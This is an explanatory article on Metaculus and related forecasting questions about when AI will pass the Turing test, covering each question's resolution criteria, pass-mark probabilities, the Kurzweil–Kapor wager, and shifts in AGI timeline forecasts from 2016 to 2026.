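# Metaculus questions on when AI will pass the Turing test, 2016 to 2026

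## How did Metaculus first turn the Turing test into a forecasting question?

The Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950, judges machine intelligence by conversation. A person exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine does well if the person often gets it wrong. People have long argued about when a machine would pass. Metaculus, a public website where users forecast events and earn scores once the outcome is known, has collected forecasts on this since 2016. Its several questions define success differently, so a machine could meet some definitions but not others. Of the first two questions, both from 2016, one took its standard from the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. The other describes a two-hour examination that people often group with Turing tests, although it doesn't require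 the machine to pass for human.

### Turing's game and Turing's forecast

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, first described a game played by a man, a woman, and an interrogator in a separate room who knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator asks questions, receives typewritten answers, and then has to say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, though the man can copy any assurance she gives. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper he gave the woman's part to a man, so the interrogator had to tell a computer from a man. Most later tests keep this simpler contest between a human and a machine.

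A machine playing Turing's game has to seem human, which can mean seeming less capable than it is. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Turing also considered the objection that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail the game for that reason. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone who had a machine that played well. Passing would therefore be some evidence that a machine thinks, but a machine might fail only because it is bad at imitating people.

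Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. This was a fairly modest claim, since guessing at random gives 50 per cent and the interrogator could still be right more often than not. Contest organisers later treated a 30 per cent error rate as a pass mark, but Turing had offered the figure only as a prediction for around the year 2000.

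Turing's prediction is incomplete as a forecasting question. It gives a rough date, a time limit, a threshold and a type of judge, but it doesn't specify how many interrogators there should be, who picks the human players, or what to conclude if nobody holds the test. Turing did mention using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics, but he cared more about whether some imaginable computer could do well than about how to run an actual contest. Anyone who wants to score forecasts has to settle the missing details in advance.

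### How a Metaculus question works

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, and Greg Laughlin, an astrophysicist, started Metaculus in 2015. Any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators choose among the proposals and help edit them. The most important part of a question is its resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine how and when it ends. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract. A question's author can also add background, but the criteria take precedence if the two conflict.

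Users give a probability on yes-or-no questions and spread probability over a range of dates on questions about when something will happen. They can change their forecasts until the question closes. Metaculus combines the forecasts into the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In an example from the site's help page, three users put an event at 80, 60 and 20 per cent, and the community prediction is 60. If the lowest forecast dropped to 1 per cent, the community prediction would still be 60. Using a median limits the effect of extreme forecasts, but it also hides minority disagreement.

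For dates, Metaculus publishes the median forecast and the two quartiles. In its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), forecasters saw a 25 per cent chance of a medal before 24 May 2026 (the first quartile), a 50 per cent chance before July 2031 (the median), and a 25 per cent chance of a wait beyond June 2037 (the third quartile). Only five people had made forecasts, which a reader could not tell from the median alone. They also put about 10 per cent on a date before 20 October 2021, less than four weeks after the question opened, which suggests that nobody had thought hard about the earliest dates.

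Metaculus administrators decide how a question resolves. They can resolve it as Yes or No, or as Ambiguous if the facts remain unclear. Since April 2023 they can also annul a question when the facts are clear but the question failed to provide for them. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* give the question's author no say in the decision. Under the same guidelines, the site normally rejects a question that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, which is enough time to look up a result but not to organise an experiment.

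Some AI milestones suit this arrangement well. Adrian (2015) asked about the board game Go in *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human*. The question opened on 22 December 2015, the crowd's forecast reached 90 per cent, and it resolved Yes on 15 March 2016, the day Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo finished its match against the champion Lee Sedol. Go has rules, rankings and an undisputed winner at the end of each game, whereas a Turing test has none of these until somebody sets one up. In 2016, the best-known people doing so regularly were the organisers of the Loebner Prize.

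### The Loebner Prize and the silver question

Hugh Loebner, an American inventor, launched the Loebner Prize contest in 1990 with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts. Each year the most human-like program won a bronze medal and usually a few thousand dollars, even if it was unconvincing. Loebner reserved two larger awards, which nobody ever won, for programs that passed the test. The silver medal, with $25,000, was for the first program that judges could not tell from a human in typed conversation. The gold medal, with $100,000, was for the first to do the same with images and sound as well, and the contest was to end once somebody won it.

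Early contests restricted the conversation to a single topic, a limit the organisers lifted in 1995. Judges had five minutes with each participant in 2003 and more than 20 minutes with each pair from 2004 to 2007. In 2008 and 2009 they had five minutes to talk to both participants simultaneously, and from 2010 they had 25. Under the five-minute rule in 2008, a program called Elbot deceived three of the twelve judges, close to the 30 per cent that people had read into Turing's forecast. Many researchers thought the contest was a distraction. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called it a publicity stunt, and other critics complained that entrants relied on conversational tricks.

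The last contest in the traditional form took place at Bletchley Park in September 2018. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the format from archived contest pages. The final had four judges, four programs and four humans. In each of the four rounds, each judge spent 25 minutes messaging one program and one human, for a total of 100 minutes per judge. To win silver, a program had to fool two of the four judges.

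With only four judges, a single final could easily award silver to a weaker program or deny it to a perfect impostor. Even if a program were so convincing that every judge could only guess, it would have a 5/16 chance (about 31 per cent) of fooling fewer than two judges and missing the medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* raises this problem but does not quantify it. A program that fooled each judge with a probability of 30 per cent, the highest rate implied by barely meeting Turing's forecast, would win silver about 35 per cent of the time if the judges decided independently.

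The questioning, more than the pass mark, kept the silver medal out of reach. To choose the finalists, the organisers gave each program 20 fixed questions with no follow-up. In the final, a judge who noticed something odd could keep asking about it, which the LessWrong post treats as by far the biggest obstacle. Mitsuku, a chatbot by Steve Worswick, won the bronze in 2018, but according to the post its transcripts show that it came nowhere near silver. Worswick pointed out that a correct answer can also give a program away. If it states the exact population of Norway, it sounds like a machine, because most people would say they had no idea.

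Metaculus opened question 73, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* (here called the silver question), in 2016, giving forecasters a horizon of about ten years. The question was named after the contest's silver medal. This was a sensible choice at the time because an outside body still held the contest every year and a silver medal would have been public news, so administrators could easily have checked the result.

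Loebner died in December 2016. In 2019 the contest's organisers dropped the hidden humans and the judges who had to tell them from programs. Instead, members of the public, including schoolchildren, chatted over four days with seventeen programs they knew were programs. Mitsuku won again, and no further contest followed, so nobody could win silver under the old rules any more.

Metaculus' title mentions passing a test but not winning the medal, which at least makes it natural to consider other tests of the same kind. The Loebner Prize had itself used both five-minute and 25-minute rounds, with four judges in some years and twelve in another, so its history could support either a generous or a strict reading of what counts as similar. Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) reused the phrase "silver Turing test" and made the event the starting point for a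 forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-level ability. The silver question closed to new forecasts in December 2024, with the forecast at 60 per cent and the outcome still undecided.

The 2021 question about the medal itself left less room for interpretation. It opened after the contest was defunct, and administrators resolved it as Ambiguous in March 2025. Annulment seems to fit Metaculus' own definitions better, because the facts were not in doubt and the question assumed a contest that no longer existed. The choice did not affect forecasters' scores, since the site scores neither outcome.

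### The parity question

Aguirre, who posts on Metaculus under his first name, took another route and designed a test from scratch. Anthony (2016), in *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, opened the question on 1 December 2016. Forecasting closes at the start of 2035, five years before the scheduled resolution. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a betting market with an earlier deadline, quotes his description of the test, which runs as follows:

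1. Three graduate students take part, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, all from universities in a recognised top 25. Whoever selects them does so independently of the interviewers.
2. Three expert interviewers choose a series of exam questions, which they design to favour the students.
3. Over two hours they put the identical series to the machine and to the students, by text, image, speech or other electronic means.
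4. All four candidates can use the internet, but none can consult another human. The machine itself must not be available online, so the students cannot simply ask it.
5. A disinterested third party scores the answers blind.

This shares much of its setup with a Turing test: expert questioners, one machine among humans, a time limit, and a verdict from someone who does not know whose answers are whose. In Turing's game the result is the interrogator's guess about which player is the machine, but here the scorer only has to mark the answers. The blinding is there just to keep the marks fair, so a scorer who recognised the machine from its prose style could still give it full marks.

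Some answers that make a witness seem human in Turing's own examples would lose marks in Aguirre's exam, such as taking 30 seconds over a sum and getting it wrong by a hundred, or declining to write a sonnet and saying he never could write poetry. Giving the exact population of Norway would earn full credit. A machine could beat all three students without hiding that it is a machine, while a chatbot good at small talk could fool a room of judges and then fail the physics questions.

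Aguirre's interviewers must also ask every candidate the same questions. A Loebner judge could pick up one strange reply and spend the remaining twenty minutes on it, but Aguirre's interviewers cannot pursue one candidate that way without putting the same question to the others. This makes his exam more like the Loebner selection round, though with much harder questions. The experts can still make the exam difficult for the machine by filling the two hours with whatever they think machines do badly.

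In October 2024, the community prediction on Anthony's question had a median of 97.5 per cent and a mean of 83.2 per cent. A gap that large means that some users gave much lower forecasts, which the median alone doesn't show.

The rule letting students use the internet was a convenience in 2016, but it has aged. Once chatbots were easily available online, a student could hand the exam to another AI, and the creator of the Manifold market added a rule against consulting other AI systems and advised redacting AI-written answers from search results. The creator also planned for the possibility that nobody ever holds the exam, in which case the market will resolve according to the creator's own estimate of the chance that an existing system could pass. Metaculus' guidelines don't allow this, since they bar a question's author from deciding how it resolves.

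## What must an AI do to pass under the questions written from 2020 to 2022?

Aguirre's 2016 exam let a machine win without passing for human. In January 2020 he returned to the Turing test, making it one of four tasks in a new question about AGI. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who writes about AI timelines, then added three more questions. He asked about a long-standing wager in May 2020, proposed a stricter definition of AGI in August 2020, and wrote a question that depends on a Turing test alone in July 2022. The last two are easy to confuse because both involve two hours of hostile questioning, but their rules differ.

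### The weak-AGI question

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened this question on 18 January 2020. It asks when a single software system will be able to do four things, all of which Aguirre considered easy for a typical college-educated person. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the list:

1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal.
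2. Score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

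The system must also be unified, so that it could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game. Aguirre added this requirement to exclude four specialised programs bundled together.

Nobody was still holding the kind of test the question named when it opened, so the 2018 Loebner final is the obvious guide. It is unclear what "reliably" means in that format. It can't mean winning nearly every time, since even a perfect impostor would often miss the medal by chance. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* rates this test as the hardest of the four tasks because it is the only adversarial one.

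The question can resolve without a Turing test taking place. Aguirre accepted either a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system meets the criteria. If people dispute the claim, Aguirre and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The resolution date is then the day somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities, which could be well before the vote.

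### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

The Long Bet question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), opened on 3 May 2020. It takes its standard from a $20,000 wager between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, which the Long Now Foundation administers. Kapor bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) gives the terms and both men's arguments.

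*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the general rules, which Kurzweil prepared in consultation with Kapor and which leave many details to a committee of three. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose a third with a middle-ground view. The committee then picks three judges and three confederates whom the judges don't know personally or by reputation. Everyone involved must be an unenhanced human by the standards of 2001. That definition rules out help from an external computer, so a judge couldn't run the replies through AI-detection software.

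In each trial, every judge interviews the computer and the three confederates by text for two hours each, which makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. The confederates have to respond in as human a way as possible, but no candidate has to tell the truth about their life. Kurzweil pointed out that the machine still has the harder job, because it has to invent a past and keep it consistent, while the humans can draw on their own.

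The computer must then meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must call it human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three confederates.

The ranking keeps a computer from passing just because the judges are generous. A judge can call all four candidates human, so a computer could meet the first condition by convincing all three judges but fail the second by coming last in every ranking.

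A full session has at least three trials, or 72 hours of interviews, but the general rules don't specify how many trials the computer must pass, so the committee would have to decide. Kurzweil or a committee member can call for an early session if they find the money for it, but the foundation doesn't have to run more than two before the final one in 2029. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a betting market on the same wager, resolves only on the foundation's announcement of a winner, so a test held elsewhere would not settle it.

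### The strong-AGI question

Barnett's August 2020 question, the strong-AGI question, has much the same form as Aguirre's but harder tasks. Aguirre chose tasks that a typical college graduate could easily do, while Barnett required only that at least some humans could do each one. A single unified system has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and, when equipped with suitable robotics, assemble a detailed model car from human-readable instructions. It also has to average 90 per cent on a broad set of exam-style questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and score 90 per cent with its first answers on the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies these criteria.

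Participants in the Turing test can exchange text, images and audio files. The judges are told to ask "interesting and difficult questions" that favour the humans, and to expose the machine. They don't have to know anything about AI, and Barnett didn't specify the number of judges or a pass mark. Although the system must pass "reliably", a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus administrators think the test was well designed. The administrators can also accept a sufficiently similar test.

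As with the weak-AGI question, a credible statement by the developers is enough to resolve this one. So is a demonstration of all four abilities, or a majority vote of Barnett and two AI experts.

The benchmark requirement must have been added after the Metaculus question opened, because Hendrycks and colleagues did not release their exam questions until later, in September 2020. The copy on Manifold also requires at least 75 per cent in every subject. The March 2026 text in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has no such minimum, so a system with one very weak subject could now qualify if its average were high enough. The Turing test is the same in both copies.

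### The long, informed, adversarial question

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) opened on 19 July 2022. Barnett dropped the robot and the benchmarks and defined the conversation much more closely. He quoted the criteria in a comment on *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*, a LessWrong post. Each adjective in the title has its own definition:

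- **Long:** the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- **Informed:** all the judges and all the confederates have an expert-level understanding of current AI and of the ways in which it fails.
- **Adversarial:** the judges do their best to expose the AI, and the confederates do their best to show that they are human.

The second requirement makes the confederates much harder for an AI to beat than ordinary volunteers would be. They know which kinds of answers are difficult for a machine to produce, and can give them without waiting for a question that calls for them. Barnett wanted all the humans to see themselves as one team that loses if the AI passes. The test can use any medium that allows natural language.

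Barnett's definition of "long" is looser than the wager's. Kurzweil's rules give every judge two hours with every candidate, whereas Barnett's wording could be read as letting ten judges share two hours with the AI. Administrators decide whether a test met the criteria, so they could still reject such a test as badly designed. They can also exclude tests with cheating, conflicts of interest or participants who ignored the rules.

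The 2022 question resolves on the date when somebody publishes a credible document showing that an AI passed such a test. A developer's assurance that its system could pass is not enough. If a laboratory built an AI that could pass but nobody organised a test, the question would stay open, although the AI's conversational ability could still count towards the weak-AGI and strong-AGI questions.

| | Weak AGI (January 2020) | Long Bet (May 2020) | Strong AGI (August 2020) | Long, informed, adversarial (July 2022) |
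|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of Turing test | Not stated; 25-minute rounds in the 2018 Loebner final | Two hours per candidate for each judge | Two hours | At least two consecutive hours |
| Judges' expertise | None required | None required; the committee chooses | None required | Experts on AI and its failures |
| Media | Text | Text | Text, images and audio | Any that allow natural language |
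| Pass mark | Not stated; two of four judges for Loebner silver | Two of three judges fooled, plus the ranking condition | No number given | Half the judges rate the AI above at least 20% of confederates |
| Is one demonstration enough? | Unclear; it must pass "reliably" | One session of at least three trials | Yes | Yes |
| Who rules on disputes | Aguirre and two AI experts | The wager's committee | Administrators on test design; Barnett and two AI experts can decide the whole question | Metaculus administrators |
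| Other tasks | Three | None | Three | None |

### Working through the 2022 pass mark

An AI passes the 2022 test if at least 50 per cent of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 per cent of the confederates. Suppose there are five confederates and ten expert judges, and each judge names one participant as the impostor. Twenty per cent of five confederates is one person, so any judge who names a confederate has rated the AI above enough of them. The AI therefore passes if at least five judges name a confederate, even if the other five correctly name the AI.

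If the AI were a perfect imitator, the judges could only guess among six participants, and each would name it one time in six. It would pass more than 99 per cent of such tests. For an imperfect AI, let *p* be the probability that a judge names it. If the judges act independently, its chance of passing is the probability that no more than five of the ten name it:

P(pass) = Σ (from k = 0 to 5) C(10, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

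An AI that each judge identifies as the AI 40 per cent of the time, well over twice the rate for a perfect imitator, passes about 83 per cent of tests. If each judge identifies it 60 per cent of the time, it still passes about 37 per cent of tests, and at 80 per cent it passes about 3 per cent.

The assumption that the experts judge independently is doubtful, because experts who read the same research will probably try the same tricks. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the AI with a 40 per cent detection rate would pass 60 per cent of the time, and the one with a 60 per cent rate would pass 40 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts matter more, because the question resolves the first time an AI passes and Barnett set no limit on the number of tries. If the tests were independent, an AI with a 37 per cent chance of passing each one would have about a 75 per cent chance of passing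 at least one of three.

The number of confederates also changes the difficulty. With only one, half the judges must rate the AI above that person, and a perfect imitator would pass a ten-judge test only 62 per cent of the time. A perfect imitator has its best chance with each judge when there are five confederates. An organiser could therefore make the test harder or easier without changing the pass mark.

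Kurzweil and Kapor's wager requires better imitation than Barnett's test does. Suppose every judge in a test with three human confederates ranks the AI third out of four for humanness. The AI has beaten one of the three confederates, which is enough under Barnett's rule, but the wager's ranking condition requires it to match at least two. Barnett's test is strict mainly about who does the judging, and its lenient pass mark hardly helps an AI that the experts can spot 80 or 90 per cent of the time.

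### Is passing a good marker of AGI?

The LessWrong post on definitions listed Barnett's August 2020 criteria under the name "Barnettian AGI". Barnett replied that they were out of date and that his new question gave a "more thorough, and clearer definition of AGI". The new definition does seem clearer, since the earlier Turing test had no pass mark and no standard for judges. Whether it is more thorough depends on what one wants to measure, because the new test specifies the conversation more fully but an AI could pass it without being able to control a robot.

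Barnett's background text, which Manifold's *AGI When?* quotes, explains why a conversation might be enough. In theory, the test should be extremely difficult for an AI unless it has broad knowledge of the world, mastery of language, common sense, great skill at deception, and reasoning at least as good as a human's. Kurzweil had made a similar case for the wager. He thought that no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence would pass a properly designed test, because a competent judge can move quickly between current events, personal history and subjective experience. An expert could also send a programming problem or a newly invented puzzle. Developers can't prepare for a fixed list of questions, because the questioning is unrestricted, and a judge who suspects a weakness can keep probing it.

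Kapor agreed that the bar was high. He could imagine a machine with a perfect SAT score, but not one that could talk convincingly about a life it had never lived. He argued that much of what people know about bodies and feelings is tacit, so a machine would not find it in books. This is a good reason to expect a machine to fail, but it also weakens the case for treating failure as a lack of general intelligence, since a machine might reason very well and still reveal itself when asked about the smell of a room.

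In *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere turned this into an objection to using the test for forecasts. He expected AI systems to keep recognisable quirks, such as bland prose, favourite phrases, or a poor grasp of shame and other things people seldom discuss. He had used DALL-E 2, an image generator, to alter a jacket in a portrait of himself, and he liked the result enough to put it on his social media profiles. The program's trouble with hands and teeth made its pictures detectable, but it didn't make this one less useful to him. A language model could likewise do a great deal of paid work even if an expert could still tell it from a human.

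Sempere had run into the problem while forecasting with the group Samotsvety. Samotsvety (2023) adapted Barnett's question for its own definition of AGI, which required a system to pass an adversarial Turing test against a person from the top 5 per cent in general knowledge who could consult experts. At least half the judges had to rate the AI above at least a third, rather than a fifth, of the confederates. The group acknowledged that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become very capable and economically valuable, and told its forecasters to follow the definition "in spirit".

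In the discussion under *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023), a commenter called aogara accepted Sempere's point and added the opposite case, in which an AI passes but changes little because regulation blocks it or because it costs more than human labour. Such an AI might also pose no existential risk if it had no goals of its own or couldn't overpower humanity. Aogara preferred to forecast economic output, existential risk itself, or the first year in which world energy use exceeds every earlier year's by 30 per cent, a measure taken from another of Barnett's Metaculus questions. Sempere replied that economic output is a flawed measure too, since Wikipedia adds far less to GDP than it is worth.

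Unrestricted questioning gives good reason to think that an AI which passes has broad ability, at least in tasks that fit into a two-hour conversation. It doesn't show that the AI could manage a project for months, or that anyone would find it cheap enough to employ. It also does little to answer Sempere's worry. Expert judges may even make the delay longer, because the better they are at finding harmless quirks, the longer a useful machine will keep failing.

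Traders on Manifold had much the same argument in 2025, when they discussed how to settle the question *Will we get AGI before 2026?* A trader called dreev thought passing a long, informed, adversarial test was necessary for AGI but perhaps not sufficient, and preferred to ask whether an AI could do everything a remote worker does. Others denied that passing was necessary. One expected judges to fill the time with trick questions that many humans would fail too. Barnett's pass mark partly answers this objection, because judges have no reason to pick out the AI over a question that the human confederates also fail. Another trader pointed out that the big laboratories try to stop people from using their models to deceive. A capable enough model could therefore fail because its developers had trained it not to pretend to be a person.

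Misha Yagudin, one of Samotsvety's forecasters, told aogara that the instruction to read the definition in spirit was meant to handle such edge cases. Aogara replied a week later that people treat AGI too much as a single thing, and that language, robotics and vision deserve separate forecasts. Such an instruction keeps a quirk in the definition from deciding the forecast, but two forecasters who follow it may have different machines in mind, which a written test was supposed to prevent.

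## How have the forecasts moved since 2016?

The two questions from 2016 are only about whether something will happen, and their recorded forecasts need little explanation. The parity forecast was already close to certainty in 2024. In October 2025 it had about 2,700 forecasters on Metaculus and was at 96 per cent, so it had little room to rise. The silver question's final forecast was 60 per cent, with 791 forecasters, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 40 to 75 per cent.

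Forecasters answer the weak-AGI and strong-AGI questions with a date, and they have moved their dates a long way in both directions. The weak-AGI median moved earlier by about two decades between late 2021 and early 2023. Both medians moved to later dates during 2025, and in 2026 the strong-AGI median moved earlier again by more than three years.

### The fall in 2022 and 2023

The early weak-AGI forecasts were unstable. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* puts the median at about 2050 in early 2020, when only about 20 people had taken part. Greg Colbourn, commenting on Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), noted that the median had dropped to 2032 by August 2020 and climbed to 2047 by October 2021. He wondered if it climbed because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4.

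Chris Leong wrote his post on 12 April 2022, when the median had just moved six years earlier, to 2036. Six days later, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) reported 2033. New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) logs the following months, starting on the afternoon of 19 April, when the median moved from November to June 2032 in under three hours.

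Other dated figures come from three sources: a reply to Gaensbauer (2022) in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*; *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which compares Metaculus with a forecasting tournament; and Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*.

| Recorded | Weak-AGI median | Strong-AGI median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
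| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – | Colbourn, under Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | Colbourn, under Leong |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – | Leong |
| 20 April 2022 | 2032 | 2045 | Reply to Gaensbauer |
| 3 July 2022 | March 2029 | – | New Savanna |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | – | New Savanna |
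| 24 March 2023 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 | Leong |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |

The Decoder also reported that the weak-AGI median was October 2042 "about a year" before July 2023. That figure can't be right for July 2022, when New Savanna recorded a median of March 2029, but it would fit the weeks before the median fell in April 2022.

Three AI results came out around the time of that drop: the image generator DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a language model whose paper suggested that developers had been training their systems inefficiently. A post on Astral Codex Ten listed all three but expressed doubt that they justified halving the expected wait from about 20 years to 10, since the previous decade had produced four or five things just as exciting. The post suggested an information cascade as another explanation. Many Metaculus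 forecasters read LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had just announced in very bleak terms that he expected AI to kill everyone fairly soon.

New forecasters may have mattered as much as new evidence. Basil Halperin, another commenter under Leong's post, found that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month, and a second commenter counted about 60 arrivals in a few days. Metaculus' rule of thumb is that roughly √n new forecasts can substantially change the community prediction on a question with n forecasters, which is about 17 new forecasts for 284 forecasters. The newcomers could therefore have moved the median by years even if no existing forecaster had changed their mind. Halperin wanted to separate the two effects, but the published median combines them.

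The strong-AGI forecasts are also hard to explain by model releases. In the LessWrong discussion of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one participant saw in a plot of these forecasts that they drifted later throughout 2021, then reversed sharply around December, before Chinchilla, PaLM or DALL-E 2 came out. Another participant thought the data were too noisy to date the reversal to a month, and suggested that forecasters might have noticed early work on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning.

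ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, after most of the fall in the weak-AGI median. The median was already in 2028 a month earlier, and on 9 December it was 30 October 2027. A New Savanna blogger who checked it for a ChatGPT effect concluded that any effect was small. By 24 March 2023, ten days after the release of GPT-4, the median had fallen by more than two years. At least one commenter in the LessWrong discussion, who didn't mention making a Metaculus forecast, gave as a reason that news about these systems had sounded like the hype about IBM's Watson until the public could use them and see the difference.

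A straight line fitted to the strong-AGI forecasts fell by 5.5 years per calendar year. At that rate, the predicted date would have met the current date on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to the forecasts from 2022 onwards put that meeting on 31 October 2023. Both dates passed without the question resolving, and the median's fall had slowed by the summer of 2023.

The forecasters hadn't expected their own forecasts to shift as they did. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked what date for AGI the site's best forecasters would be predicting two years later. When it closed in April 2022, its 81 participants had a median of May 2035 and a lower quartile of May 2031, but the answer turned out to be June 2030.

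There was also some reason to doubt that the community was good at forecasting AI. Replying to Leong in 2023, Vasco Grilo compared Brier scores, which average the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 per cent gives 0.25. A year before resolution, the community prediction scored 0.254 on AI questions and 0.145 on all questions. Only 13 AI questions had been open long enough to count, so this is weak evidence, but it does not support treating a change in the median as a discovery about AI.

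### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Copies of Metaculus pages make the next few years easier to follow. The table below adds one such copy, from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, and a figure from *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), an episode of the podcast Rob Wiblin hosts for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Quartiles are in brackets where known.

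| Recorded | Weak AGI | Strong AGI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | – | January 2032 (July 2027 – April 2043) | Metaculus |
| 30 December 2024 | October 2026 (September 2025 – May 2029) | – | Metaculus |
| 22 February 2025 | – | April 2030 (October 2026 – April 2038) | Metaculus |
| 26 June 2025 | February 2027 | July 2033 | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 – May 2030) | – | Metaculus |
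| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 – June 2030) | – | Metaculus |
| Late 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 – June 2045) | Metaculus |
| January 2026 | – | November 2033 | Wiblin |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) | Metaculus |
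| 6 December 2026 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |

Wiblin describes the strong-AGI median as moving from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later. In between, the median first moved earlier, to April 2030. This coincided with the excitement about OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

Wiblin thought the forecasts moved later because excitement wore off in the second half of 2025. Developers had hoped that training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, would also make models better at messier work, but it largely didn't. He thought that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models had come from giving them longer to think, and that it would be too expensive to keep increasing that time. He also said that AI systems still didn't learn on the job as a new employee does. He was not very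 confident in his explanation overall.

Wiblin's explanation doesn't fit the timing on Metaculus well. The strong-AGI median had already reached July 2033 by 26 June, so about nine-tenths of the move from its February low happened before the second half of the year. Wiblin was explaining the mood of people who follow AI closely, and he may be right about them, but something else probably moved the Metaculus median first. About 300 people joined the question between February and late 2025, increasing the number of forecasters by a fifth, so a change in who was forecasting is again a possible cause.

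Between February 2025 and February 2026, Metaculus also moved the end of the question's date range from December 2199 to 2079. This is unlikely to have caused the drift. Forecasters could still assign probability to dates after 2079, which would leave the median where it was. If Metaculus had instead discarded that probability and rescaled the rest, the median would have moved earlier. The change can't explain the return in 2026 either, because the range already ended in 2079 when the median was April 2033.

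In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) called his January episode possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published. Programmers had found in December that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could carry out substantial projects alone. AI companies' revenue had then grown faster than almost anyone expected, and Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its own research. Wiblin also withdrew much of his argument about thinking time, after Redwood Research found that AI's cost on one set of tasks had stayed at about 3 per cent of a human's. He had shortened his timelines by about a year.

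If these were the reasons, the strong-AGI median responded slowly. In late January, well after the enthusiasm for Claude Opus 4.5 began, the median was still November 2033. The largest recorded part of the return came between mid-March and late October, and too much happened in those seven months to credit any one release.

Metaculus lets users attach "key factors" to a question and vote on them, but the list doesn't show what changed anyone's forecast. The factor with the most votes in February 2026 was a war between China and Taiwan, which hadn't happened. Several labels also seem to be reversed. In December 2026, reliable AI agents were labelled as delaying AGI and a collapse in funding as hastening it. A more plausible entry is a 10 November 2026 post on the AI Futures blog, which argued that an intelligence explosion would probably come in 2027 after all. The post may have contributed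 to a shift in the strong-AGI median, which moved seven months earlier between 26 October and 6 December.

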